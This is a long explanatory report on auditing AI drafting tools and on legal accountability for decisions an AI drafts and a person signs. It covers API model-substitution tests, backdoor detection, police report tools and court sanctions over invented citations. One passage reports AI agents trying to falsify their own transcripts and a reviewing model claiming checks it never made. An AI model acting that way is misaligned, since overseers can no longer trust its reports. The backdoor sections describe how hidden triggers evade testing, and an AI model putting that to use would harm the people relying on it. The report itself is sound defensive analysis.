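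Honest services also differ, since each company chooses its own settings for randomness and repetition. To allow for these differences, a tester has to tolerate larger deviations, which makes small substitutions harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses this by examining answers one at a time. An honest service's settings tend to shift all its answers together, while a substitute model produces individual answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to write.

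The tester runs a copy of the claimed model and gives each answer the score

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²).

For each token t, sₜ measures how improbable the token is under the claimed model, Hₜ is the average value the model would produce at that point, and σₜ² is the variance. The tester adjusts the copy's randomness setting until the scores centre on zero, which removes much of the shift caused by honest settings, and then counts the answers that score above 3. If the scores followed a bell curve, only about one honest answer in 740 would score that high. The service fails if the count exceeds a limit set by running the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

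When a substitute answered a tenth of 200 requests, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. For each of the 26 honest services, it raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits. Two older tests, including a version of the one by Gao and colleagues, detected no substitutions at this rate when they had to tolerate the same range of honest settings.

The method failed in one case, when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform. It never detected a 10% substitution in longer answers, and detected a 25% substitution only 7% of the time. TokenRhythm's researchers adapted the competing tests themselves and created the substitutions by mixing answers, so an independent comparison would be useful.

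Two other papers report better results by examining different behaviour. *KBF* (2026) identifies models by the limits of their knowledge. It detected all 155 substitutions in its tests and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of genuine services, though that is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 17%. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools a model uses in a given situation, and it told the models apart in all 630 pairs tested. That approach could suit a drafting tool that selects which documents to open.

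### Comparing a tool with its own past

These tests need a trusted reference. If a model's developer keeps the weights secret, the only reference may be the developer's own service. An outsider can use that service to check a reseller, but not to check the developer. The agency can still compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones.

Chauvin and colleagues found a cheap way to detect a change by repeating certain prompts and checking whether the first token of the response still varies. With randomness turned off, a model gives the most probable first token. For a few prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and tiny variations in the calculation decide between them. Even a small change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time.

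The researchers monitor five such prompts and ask each three times. Getting the same token all three times on one prompt is weak evidence of a change, because an unchanged model with an even tie would do that a quarter of the time. It would do so on all five prompts only about one time in a thousand.

Daily checks of 53 commercial services over 23 days found lasting changes in eight. Together AI confirmed one of these changes in its changelog. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents a year for each service. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) showed that a similarly cheap test can detect a single step of additional training if the service also reveals the probability of each token.

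An agency would need direct access to the model for this test, because a drafting tool normally adds its own instructions to each request. About a fifth of the services in a wider survey had no suitable prompts. A positive result doesn't show what changed or whether the letters are now worse. The agency has to run its test claims again and question the vendor to find that out.

### Changes that affect only rare cases

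Suppose someone alters the tool so that it misbehaves only when a claim mentions one particular employer, who appears in one claim in 10,000. If the agency tests 250 claims chosen at random, the chance that any of them mentions the employer is

1 − 0.9999²⁵⁰ ≈ 2.5%.

It would take about 30,000 claims to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one odd answer. Even then, a two-sample test would probably miss the change, because one odd answer hardly affects an average over thousands.

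The trigger could also be a secret input that never occurs by accident, such as a particular string of 16 letters. There are about 4.4 × 10²² such strings, so a tester who tried a billion a second would need more than a million years to try them all.

A hidden mechanism of this kind is called a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are undetectable in a precise sense. They consider a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or refuse. Whoever trains the classifier keeps a secret key, and can use it to reverse the decision on any application by changing the application slightly.

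They proved two main results:

- If secure digital signatures exist, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that nobody who can only submit inputs and see outputs will find even one input on which the altered and original versions differ. This assumes that the tester lacks the key and has a realistic amount of computing power.
- For certain simple training methods, the backdoor stays hidden even from a tester who has the complete model and its training data. This rests on stronger assumptions, namely that particular mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient program to solve.

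The theorem's first result rules out a general guarantee from testing, so an agency that can only send claims to a remote tool and read the drafts can't prove that the tool has no backdoor, however many claims it sends. Neither result shows that any drafting tool contains a backdoor. Both concern classifiers, and the second covers much simpler models than those that write letters.

According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), later work produced backdoors for some language models that stay hidden even from people who have the weights, but these are still far from practical. The 2026 paper itself describes backdoors in deep networks that stay hidden however much computing power the tester has.

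### What backdoor detection can do

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved a more encouraging result about backdoors that enter a model only through false labels in its training data. The swapped choices that Wu added to training data are a corruption of this general kind. To plant such a backdoor, the attacker has to use labelled examples to teach the model a rule for recognising the trigger. A defender who has the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the same rule by repeating the attacker's training. The attacker can't prevent this by choosing a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn, because the model would also fail to learn it.

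In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, attackers and defenders likewise succeeded or failed together. But an agency may have difficulty getting the examples. If the tool wrongly refuses everyone who worked for one employer, the agency first has to find enough of those refusals. The proof also doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights directly or manipulates the random numbers used in training.

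Practical scanners require less from the defender but offer no proof. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a scanner for models whose weights are public. The scanner tries to make a model reproduce training examples it has memorised, then looks for recurring phrases that could be triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and that it may miss triggers that vary or depend on context. AI News points out that the scanner needs the model's weights, so a customer can't use it on a remote service.

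Another group tested the scanner's premise on a model with a planted backdoor that responded to people obsessed with Harry Potter. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that only one of 512 random outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it.

A backdoor may be easier to catch when it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites experiments in which simple programs read a model's internal activity to tell whether it was about to misbehave or was operating normally. They scored above 99%, where 50% is chance. But the experimenters had built those models for the tests, and an attacker who knew about the detector could train a model to evade it.

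Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it, even with access only to the model's inputs and outputs. Their methods depend on the correct answers following certain mathematical patterns. Nobody has shown that decisions about good cause for leaving a job follow such patterns.

### An unchanged tool can still be wrong about its own work

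If the agency has matched every hash and found no backdoor, it is running the tool it tested, including any faults the tool already had. One possible fault is a false account of the tool's own work, such as a draft that ends with "All documents in the file have been reviewed" when the tool never opened the doctor's note.

Asking the tool whether anyone has changed it is a poor test, because language models are unreliable even about simple facts about themselves. When Cai and colleagues asked models how many parameters they had or whether someone had compressed them, fewer than 5% of the answers were right, and many were refusals or inventions. The researchers could also get models from other companies to identify themselves as Meta's Llama by adding one sentence to the models' instructions.

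AI models can also give false accounts of their own work. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents tried to falsify their own transcripts. In a much milder case, Lijo's reviewing model often labeled an error rate as unverified and then checked nothing. If nobody had altered either model's file, its hash would still have matched that of the developer's copy.

The software around the model can keep a more reliable record. If it logs every file the tool opens, and the tool can't edit the log, the agency can compare the log with the statement in the draft that everything was reviewed. This would expose a tool that never opened the doctor's note. If the tool did open the note, the officer still has to read it herself to judge whether the draft gave it enough weight.

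## What happens when the tool keeps no trace of its draft? The case of police reports

Comparing a tool's draft with the signed document requires a copy of the draft. Draft One, the best-known tool for writing police reports, did not keep one. Axon, the American company that also sells Tasers and many of the body cameras police wear, launched Draft One in 2024, and its use has spread beyond the United States. *RCMP quietly testing AI-drafted reports from body camera audio* (Nardi, 2026) describes a year-long trial that Canada's national police force began in July 2025 at ten of its detachments.

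### From body camera to signed report

A police officer selects a body-camera recording and enters a few details, such as the type of incident and whether anyone was arrested. Software transcribes the audio, and a language model turns the transcript into a first-person narrative, following Axon's instructions. The model was OpenAI's GPT-4 when Stanley (2024) wrote *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The model works from the audio alone and leaves marked gaps for the officer to fill. The officer edits the draft, confirms having reviewed it, and files the report.

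An Axon manager told Fortune (2024) that turning down the model's "creativity dial" helps it stick to the facts. But reducing randomness this way can't correct transcription errors or add something the officer saw but nobody said aloud.

Most criminal convictions in the United States come from guilty pleas, so in most cases no jury hears the officer cross-examined. Stanley points out that in minor cases the police report is often the only account besides the defendant's that lawyers and judges have when they decide on charges, plea bargains and sentences. If a case does reach trial, months or years later, the officer typically relies on the report for the details, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*. The officer could then repeat a mistake from the draft under oath.

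Axon's default settings exclude felonies and incidents that end in an arrest. But Stanley quotes Axon executives as saying that agencies were rapidly turning these limits off, and that most agencies using the tool at the time used it for all incidents.

### The draft that disappears

In July 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, reported that Axon's Draft One saved neither its first draft nor any later version. EFF based its investigation on police records and Axon's user manuals. Many officers pasted the text into another company's records system, and the draft disappeared when they closed the window. After that, the only way to tell the officer's words from the tool's was to ask the officer. If an officer had generated several drafts from one recording, nobody could check whether the drafts were consistent.

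The logs that departments could export recorded that an officer had requested a draft, signed the acknowledgement or changed the settings, but contained none of the text. Some departments couldn't list the reports written with Draft One. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that these reports were "not searchable". The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from four months because each had a disclosure containing the words "Draft One".

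Axon chose this design. When asked at a public discussion whether anyone could later tell the AI's text from the officer's, a product manager said that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

Axon defended Draft One more fully in a statement to Belanger (2025), in *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*. The company said that police departments have long kept only the final, approved report, and that Draft One does the same. It also said that the officer must review the text and remains responsible for it, and that an unalterable audit trail records each use of the tool. Axon had also recently let agencies export the number of drafts each officer had generated and submitted. Another Axon employee compared the drafts to those an officer types and deletes in a word processor.

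EFF objects that a word processor holds one person's changing account, while Draft One's text comes from a second party. This is the stronger argument, because an officer who deletes their own sentences was at the scene and can answer questions about them. A lawyer could ask for a new draft from the surviving recording, but the model or Axon's instructions may have changed by then, and even an unchanged model can word a second draft differently.

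### Does the tool save time?

Axon advertised Draft One with a testimonial from police in Fort Collins, Colorado, who reported spending 82% less time on reports. According to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*, that figure came from officers' own estimates.

*No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) measured how long officers took to write reports. The researchers randomly assigned 42 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual. The department's records system logged when an officer opened each report and when they sent it for review, which provided times for 755 reports.

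Reports in the Draft One group took about 30 minutes less on average, but the times varied so widely that the difference could easily be due to chance. The published standard error gives a 95% confidence interval from 107 minutes saved to 48 minutes lost. On a logarithmic scale, which reduces the influence of a few extremely long reports, the difference shrank to about 2%, with an interval from roughly 20% faster to 20% slower. That range is consistent with a modest saving in Manchester, but not with one close to 82%. A comparison using 6,084 reports from a full year also found no significant effect.

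The narrative is only part of a police report. Officers also fill in fields for every witness, suspect and piece of property, and many already use templates for common offences. Drafting the narrative faster may therefore save little time overall, and officers who consider only drafting time could overestimate the saving.

Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after a three-month trial. According to EFF, their deputy chief said the time officers spent reviewing drafts cut into the time saved.

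At Hertfordshire Constabulary in England, researchers evaluated the first version of a different tool, which turned video interviews with victims of domestic abuse into witness statements. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* reports that the AI's statements were harder to read than those written by officers, and that some contained invented material. Adams told the ACLU that the tool added 18.5 minutes to each incident.

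### What supervisors notice

A supervisor normally approves a police report after the officer signs it. To find out what supervisors notice, Adams and other researchers gave 80 reports from the Manchester trial to 92 sergeants and more senior officers, who had been approving reports for an average of 21.8 years. The ACLU says that officers had used Draft One for 20 of the 80 reports.

The supervisors did no better than a coin flip at guessing which reports were AI-assisted. They gave both kinds similar ratings for overall quality and approved about 22% of each. But they rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy, which Adams describes as a drop from roughly the 50th percentile to the 36th.

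The accuracy result calls for some caution. If there were no real difference, a gap at least that large would still appear in about one in 26 experiments (p = 0.038), and the researchers compared six qualities, which made a chance finding more likely. The ratings also measure how accurate a report seemed, not how many errors it contained when checked against the recording.

The supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete, which makes sense for text drafted only from sound. More worryingly, they approved them just as often as the other reports. If experienced supervisors can't recognise an AI-assisted report, a defence lawyer probably can't either, unless the report discloses that AI was used. Many departments trying the tool did not disclose this, according to Marketplace's *Police depts. are quietly disabling AI report safeguards* (2025).

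### Flying squirrels and false threats

Axon offers departments a way to check that officers read their drafts. Draft One can insert a silly sentence at random, such as one about a flying squirrel entering the scene, which the officer is supposed to find and delete. An officer who leaves the sentence in has not read the report, so the department can catch blind approval with little effort and without anyone listening to the recording.

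Axon's chief executive said that most agencies told the company they wouldn't use the feature that plants errors in drafts. A department has reason to hesitate, since the defence could use a planted sentence about a squirrel to discredit a sworn report if an officer failed to remove it. Software safeguards can also fail. Axon told one Colorado department that a bug had, at least three times, let officers bypass its protections against submitting unread reports.

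Genuine errors are sometimes as absurd as planted ones. In Heber City, Utah, a test of Draft One produced a report in which an officer turned into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. According to Sims's *That time when an AI police report hallucinated an officer*, the officer editing the report noticed the error. In a department that plants nonsense, an officer might mistake such an error for another test, delete it and never report the fault.

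The more serious objection is that dangerous errors tend to look ordinary. *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn’t save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes a case reported by Australia's ABC News in October 2026. Draft One wrote that a person with a hidden firearm had "previously made threats" against a woman's life, but on the body-camera footage the woman said there were "no threats or anything like that".

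An officer caught the mistake while testing the tool on a past case. The sentence fits a report about a hidden gun, so a reader would have to check the recording to learn that it was false. An officer finishing a shift has much less reason to do that than someone testing the tool. At a police chiefs' conference in 2026, the lawyer Eric Atstupenas warned that officers may check their first few AI reports against the recording and then gradually stop, a form of automation bias.

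Planted squirrels are therefore useful only as a minimum test. Planting a false threat would test whether officers check the recording, but a department could do this safely only on closed cases, or with software that rejected any report still containing the planted sentence.

### What California and Utah require

California's legislature responded to the missing drafts with SB 524, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* explains that a report written with AI must name the program and carry the officer's signed verification, and that the department must keep the first AI draft and an audit trail for as long as it keeps the official report. The disclosure must appear on every page, and the audit trail must identify the footage or audio used to produce the draft, according to Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements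 for police use of generative AI report writing*.

Utah's SB 180, also passed in 2025, requires a disclaimer and the author's certification that they checked the report for accuracy. According to EFF, only California's law, of the two, requires departments to keep the first draft. After a Utah officer certifies a report, the department can still discard that draft, which is the best evidence of how much the officer corrected.

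Police groups in California objected to the administrative burden, although the head of one group said amendments had improved the bill. Storing a page of text costs almost nothing. Most of the burden is in finding old drafts and handing them over, and departments could avoid that work only by withholding the drafts from people who might need them.

The version of Draft One that EFF investigated in 2025 did not meet the California requirement. EFF saw three options for departments: get Axon to change the product, have officers save the drafts themselves, or stop using it. Axon said it was committed to complying with the law. Police in Fresno said their system already produced disclosures and audit trails and needed only a minor change to put the disclosure on every page. But an "audit trail" may be a list of clicks that doesn't include the draft, so neither statement establishes that Draft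 One now keeps its drafts. A department can check by trying to retrieve the first draft of an old report.

Some prosecutors have gone further than either state's law. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, has refused AI-assisted narratives since September 2024. Connecticut's chief state's attorney confirmed a similar moratorium in 2026.

### What a retained draft can show

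Suppose a defendant's lawyer in a case like the Australian one has the recording, the first draft and the signed report, and the woman says on the recording that there were no threats.

| First draft | Signed report | What the lawyer can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | Threats | The tool introduced the error and the officer signed it |
| No threats | Threats | Someone added the threat after the tool had written the draft |
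| Threats | No threats | Someone corrected the tool's error |

Without the draft, the lawyer can't tell the first case from the second. The signed report is wrong in both, but in the second someone may have invented evidence. An officer caught in a contradiction could also claim "the AI wrote that", as EFF warns, and nobody could easily disprove it.

A draft can also show what someone removed. If the draft included the woman's denial and the signed report doesn't, the deletion may help the defence. Under the Supreme Court's 1963 decision in *Brady v. Maryland*, American prosecutors must hand over evidence that favours the defendant. Stanley asks whether that duty covers AI drafts. With many drafts from one department, lawyers or auditors could count how often officers change anything and see which errors recur. Journalists would find this harder because California exempts police reports from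 public records requests, according to EFF.

The draft can't show why someone made a change. An officer who adds "he clenched his fists" may be describing something the microphone couldn't record, or making it up. Under SB 524, the AI draft does not count as the officer's own statement, so a lawyer probably can't present the addition as a change in the officer's story. An unedited draft is also ambiguous, because the officer may have skipped the review or checked every line and found nothing wrong. If the officer generated three drafts and used the third, comparing the final report with only the first draft won't separate the officer's words from the tool's.

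Slant in a draft may also escape notice. Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, warns that companies could train their AI to hide the use of their own products or make them look good. Axon sells Tasers, so it has a possible motive to make drafts play down their effects. Stanley gives no evidence that any company has done this. If one did, the slant would already be in the first draft, and a lawyer would need the recording and the company's instructions to the model to find it. The stored draft is also only as trustworthy as the system that holds it, so it belongs in a tamper-evident log.

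Even a stored draft would not show what the officer remembered before reading it. Stanley argues in a 2024 paper that the camera recording and the officer's memory should be separate pieces of evidence, and that a draft made from the recording can change the memory. He suggests that officers dictate their own account and let software transcribe and tidy it, while the department keeps the audio. Officers would still avoid the typing, and a lawyer could compare what the officer said with what the camera recorded.

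## Who answers in law for a decision that an AI drafted and a person signed?

Axon says that a police officer who signs an AI-drafted report remains responsible for it. American courts take the same view of lawyers, based on existing rules. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that its legal arguments have a basis in law.

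### Lawyers who signed invented cases

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that he was injured on a flight. Avianca argued that he had sued too late, and Mata's lawyers replied with a filing that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. According to Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), Steven Schwartz researched and wrote the filing but could not practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it. LoDuca checked the style and grammar but read none of the cases, because he had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and trusted him.

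Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but he held that lawyers must ensure the accuracy of what they file, and he sanctioned both men. Their conduct after the filing made matters much worse. Avianca reported in March 2023 that it could not find the cases, but the lawyers did not begin to admit the truth until late May. In the meantime, LoDuca falsely told the court that he was on vacation, to get Schwartz more time. Their firm shared the penalty because Rule 11 makes a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers except in exceptional circumstances. ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* reports that they had to pay $5,000 and write to each judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion.

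Some penalties are now much heavier. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark suit in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in a lawyer's brief did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment against his client, who lost without a ruling on the merits. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 to the attorney who had reported the false citations. *Atty Can't Duck Sanctions Over Alleged AI Fake Citations* (Muyskens, 2026) reports that a Massachusetts judge removed a lawyer from a case over fictitious citations and refused to reconsider.

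More reviewers do not necessarily help. In an Illinois case from December 2025, a law firm partner used ChatGPT to write part of a brief. Other partners reviewed it, as she knew they would, but the lead lawyer said he didn't consider checking the cases part of his final review. The court fined the firm $50,000 and the partner $10,000, according to Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*. The partner and other lawyers at the firm had published articles about the dangers of unverified AI text.

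A lawyer who is warned about one error may still not check for others. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk found invented quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge then found seven more quotations that were false or misrepresented, fined him $1,000 and sent him on a course.

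Courts can consider how much chance a signer had to check a document. *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (Keckley, 2026) reports on a Delaware judge who found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two of them. The third, a local lawyer, said he had received the filing at the last minute but accepted responsibility for it anyway. A benefits officer with five minutes per letter might hope for similar leniency from her employer, though she would still be the person who approved the letter.

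Williams describes a model rule from New York's courts that judges have been able to adopt since June 2026. Under the rule, signing an AI-assisted filing certifies that the signer reviewed it carefully and made sure it contains no invented material. Where a judge adopts the rule, it also binds people who represent themselves, and they have the least means of checking a filing.

### Orders that judges signed but did not write

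The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, notes that judges in many American state courts commonly sign orders drafted by a lawyer for one side. A judge who does this is an approver in much the same sense as the benefits officer.

In Georgia, Nimat Shahid asked a court to reopen her divorce, saying that her husband had not tried hard enough to find her before the case went ahead without her. The court refused in an order that relied on two cases that do not exist. An appeal court normally presumes that a trial court followed the law, and without a transcript of the hearing it would usually leave the order alone. But in *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), the appeal court held that the fictitious cases had rebutted this presumption. It vacated (cancelled) the order and sent the case back for a new hearing. It also imposed the maximum penalty of $2,500 on the husband's lawyer, whose appeal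 brief contained more false citations.

A Georgia court sentenced Hannah Payne to life in prison plus 13 years for murder and other crimes. A prosecutor then used AI to write her arguments against a new trial and most of the judge's order refusing one. According to *Payne v. State* (Land, 2026), the order contained numerous citations to cases that did not exist or did not support the point. The Supreme Court of Georgia vacated the order, barred both sides from drafting its replacement, and suspended the prosecutor from practising before that court for six months.

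Neither appeal court could tell from the signed order who had inserted the false cases. In Watkins, the court made no finding about "who (or what)" had inserted them. The prosecutor in Payne's case first said she did not believe the false cases were in the version she had submitted, which someone had since revised. After the Supreme Court demanded an explanation, she admitted that AI had produced citations and that nobody had verified them. The court also ordered the state to hand over its correspondence with the trial judge about the draft. An audit trail with the first draft and every later edit could have shown who inserted the cases.

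Neither ruling penalised the judge who had signed. The judge's decision lost its legal force, and the lawyer who drafted it paid a penalty or faced suspension. This remedy also depends on somebody objecting. *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (Berman, 2026) describes another such order from Georgia and mentions a litigant who forfeited the argument that a court had relied on fictitious cases.

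In 2025, two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that their staff had used AI to draft, after lawyers pointed out errors. One ruling had false quotations, and the other named people who were not parties to the case, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*. Neals (2025) explained in a letter that a student intern had used ChatGPT against his instructions, and that his office had published an early draft before the usual checks. Wingate gave a similar account of a clerk who used Perplexity, according to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members led to error-riddled opinions*.

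Yet both judges had signed the rulings (The Washington Times, 2025). If the drafts had not been reviewed, a reader who took the signatures as evidence of review would have been wrong. Senator Charles Grassley argued that a judge cannot blame an intern, just as a lawyer cannot blame a paralegal. He also pointed out that the parties could afford lawyers who spotted the errors, and that a poorer litigant might never have found them.

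Neals replaced his spoken rule against AI with a written one. New York's courts allow judges to use AI for drafting but not for judgment, according to Williams. A judge who reads a persuasive draft before forming a view may find it hard to keep the two separate.

### When a signed letter is not a decision

The Georgia appeals concerned faulty decisions. An Australian court had to consider whether a government letter recorded any decision at all.

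In late 2014, Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. After Pintarich spoke to an official, the office sent him a letter agreeing to accept A$839,115.43, including estimated interest, by the end of January. He paid on time with a loan from a bank that had relied on the letter. In 2016 the office cancelled only a very small part of the interest and still wanted the rest.

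*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (Kerr, Moshinsky and Derrington, 2018) describes how the official, Ian Celantano, typed details into a template and a computer system generated the letter, which carried a senior official's name. Celantano never read the letter before it went out, and he could not explain how the sentence about interest got there.

Two of the three judges held that nobody had decided to cancel the interest. They took their test from an earlier refugee case, as AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains. Under that test, a decision generally requires a person's mental process of reaching a conclusion and then an outward act that makes the conclusion final. The letter was an outward act, but Celantano had not reached any conclusion about the interest. The two judges agreed with Pintarich about the letter's natural meaning and accepted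 that the result might seem unfair, but they thought such cases would be rare. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal, according to The Tax Institute (2018).

Justice Kerr dissented, noting that Celantano had the authority to cancel the interest, was doing his job and meant to send a letter. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake and signs it without checking. That letter would still be a decision, even though it was not the one the official intended. Otherwise, Kerr argued, any agency could disown a letter by saying that its official had been thinking something else. He also expected the problem to become more common, because computers increasingly produce decisions without any human thought.

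From the recipient's point of view, Kerr has the better argument, since nobody outside the office can know what an official was thinking. But the majority's rule can sometimes help the recipient. If the officer decided on six weeks and the warehouse worker's letter says "six months", the worker could argue that nobody decided on six months. On Kerr's approach, the six-month refusal would stand until the agency or a court corrected it.

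The court did not decide whether the office had made a contract with Pintarich or could not go back on its word, because his lawyers raised those arguments too late. Celantano hadn't read the letter at all, but an officer who skims a draft for ten seconds and clicks "approve" has engaged in some mental process, and the two-part test gives little guidance on whether that is enough.

The outcome depended on evidence of what Celantano had been thinking. The trial judge relied partly on a note Celantano made three days before the letter, in which he wrote that Pintarich should pay the tax "whilst we consider the remission" of the interest. The note that the benefits officer writes before opening a draft could serve as similar evidence, for or against the agency.

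### When human involvement is only nominal

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for some contracts, for decisions that a law authorises and for explicit consent. An organisation might hope to avoid the rule by having a person sign at the end.

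The EU Court of Justice made that harder in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused someone a loan, that person asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score. SCHUFA explained only its general method and argued that the lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

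The judges were concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not get an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender could not give one because it would not know how the score worked.

A drafted refusal letter goes further than a score because it contains the outcome and the reasons. If officers approve nearly every draft, a claimant could argue that the tool takes the decisions, though this would extend the reasoning of the ruling, which did not concern drafted letters. The approval rate alone would not settle the point. The agency would have a stronger case if it could show how long officers spent on each file, what they changed and how many planted errors they caught. The vendor's position may differ from SCHUFA's. If the vendor handles the data only on the agency's instructions, the agency remains the main party responsible for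 the decision.

Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone deciding whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The Act doesn't set a minimum review time or a list of steps, but ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. Under more specific guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

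An agency that fails the British test may still have acted lawfully, because the same Act relaxed the old restrictions. Organisations may take many significant decisions by machine if they tell the people affected, let them respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including health information. If the tool's draft relied on the doctor's note in the warehouse worker's case and the officer merely clicked to approve it, the agency would therefore need one of a few specific legal grounds.

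### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act regulates the tool before anything goes wrong. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits. A tool that only performs a narrow procedural or preparatory task can fall outside the high-risk category, and a vendor might argue that its tool qualifies for this exemption. That argument fails if the tool profiles people, and it would be weak if the tool recommends a refusal.

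Three articles are relevant to sign-off. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it operates. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. The organisation must also tell people that it uses such a system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

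The logging duty in Article 12 refers to events and, unlike California's law on police reports, does not expressly require anyone to keep the first draft. Logs kept for only six months would also be gone before an appeal that begins a year later, though other laws may require longer storage.

The duty of oversight depends on staff having enough time. *Flow-by-Flow* expresses this as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items to review, L the time each one needs and C the reviewers' total time. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, reviewing 200 letters a day takes about 67 hours, or nine officers. An agency with three officers can give each letter less than seven minutes, regardless of its oversight policy. The paper cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners with less time for each application searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.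 Article 26 requires "necessary support" but does not specify a review time.

These duties were due to apply to benefits tools from August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as benefits decisions, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

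### When the vendor is liable

A vendor usually answers under contract to the agency that bought its tool. Such contracts often limit the vendor's liability and require the agency to review every output, so the agency may have accepted most of the risk. The person who received the letter has no contract with the vendor.

That person may still have a claim under another law. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected job applicant sued Workday, which sells recruitment software to employers. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed part of the discrimination claim to go ahead. She reasoned that employers had allegedly delegated the task of rejecting candidates to the software, which could make Workday their agent. She was deciding only whether the case could proceed and did not rule on whether the software had discriminated.

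The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A person injured by a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. The manufacturer may also be liable for a defect introduced by a later update.

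The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and certain damage to property and data, but not purely financial loss. Suppose a tool drafts a message telling a parent that their child has a stomach bug when the child has diabetic ketoacidosis, and a hurried physician sends it. If the tool was defective and the child suffered harm, the family could claim against the manufacturer. The physician's carelessness would not reduce what the manufacturer owed them, although the manufacturer might recover a share from the clinic. The warehouse worker has lost only money, so the directive does not cover that loss.

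A vendor could also argue that a false sentence in a draft is merely information, which the directive's preamble says is not a product. The family would answer that the defect was in the software that wrote the sentence, and courts have yet to settle the point. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate directive that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI when someone was at fault.

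### The Post Office and the presumption that computers work

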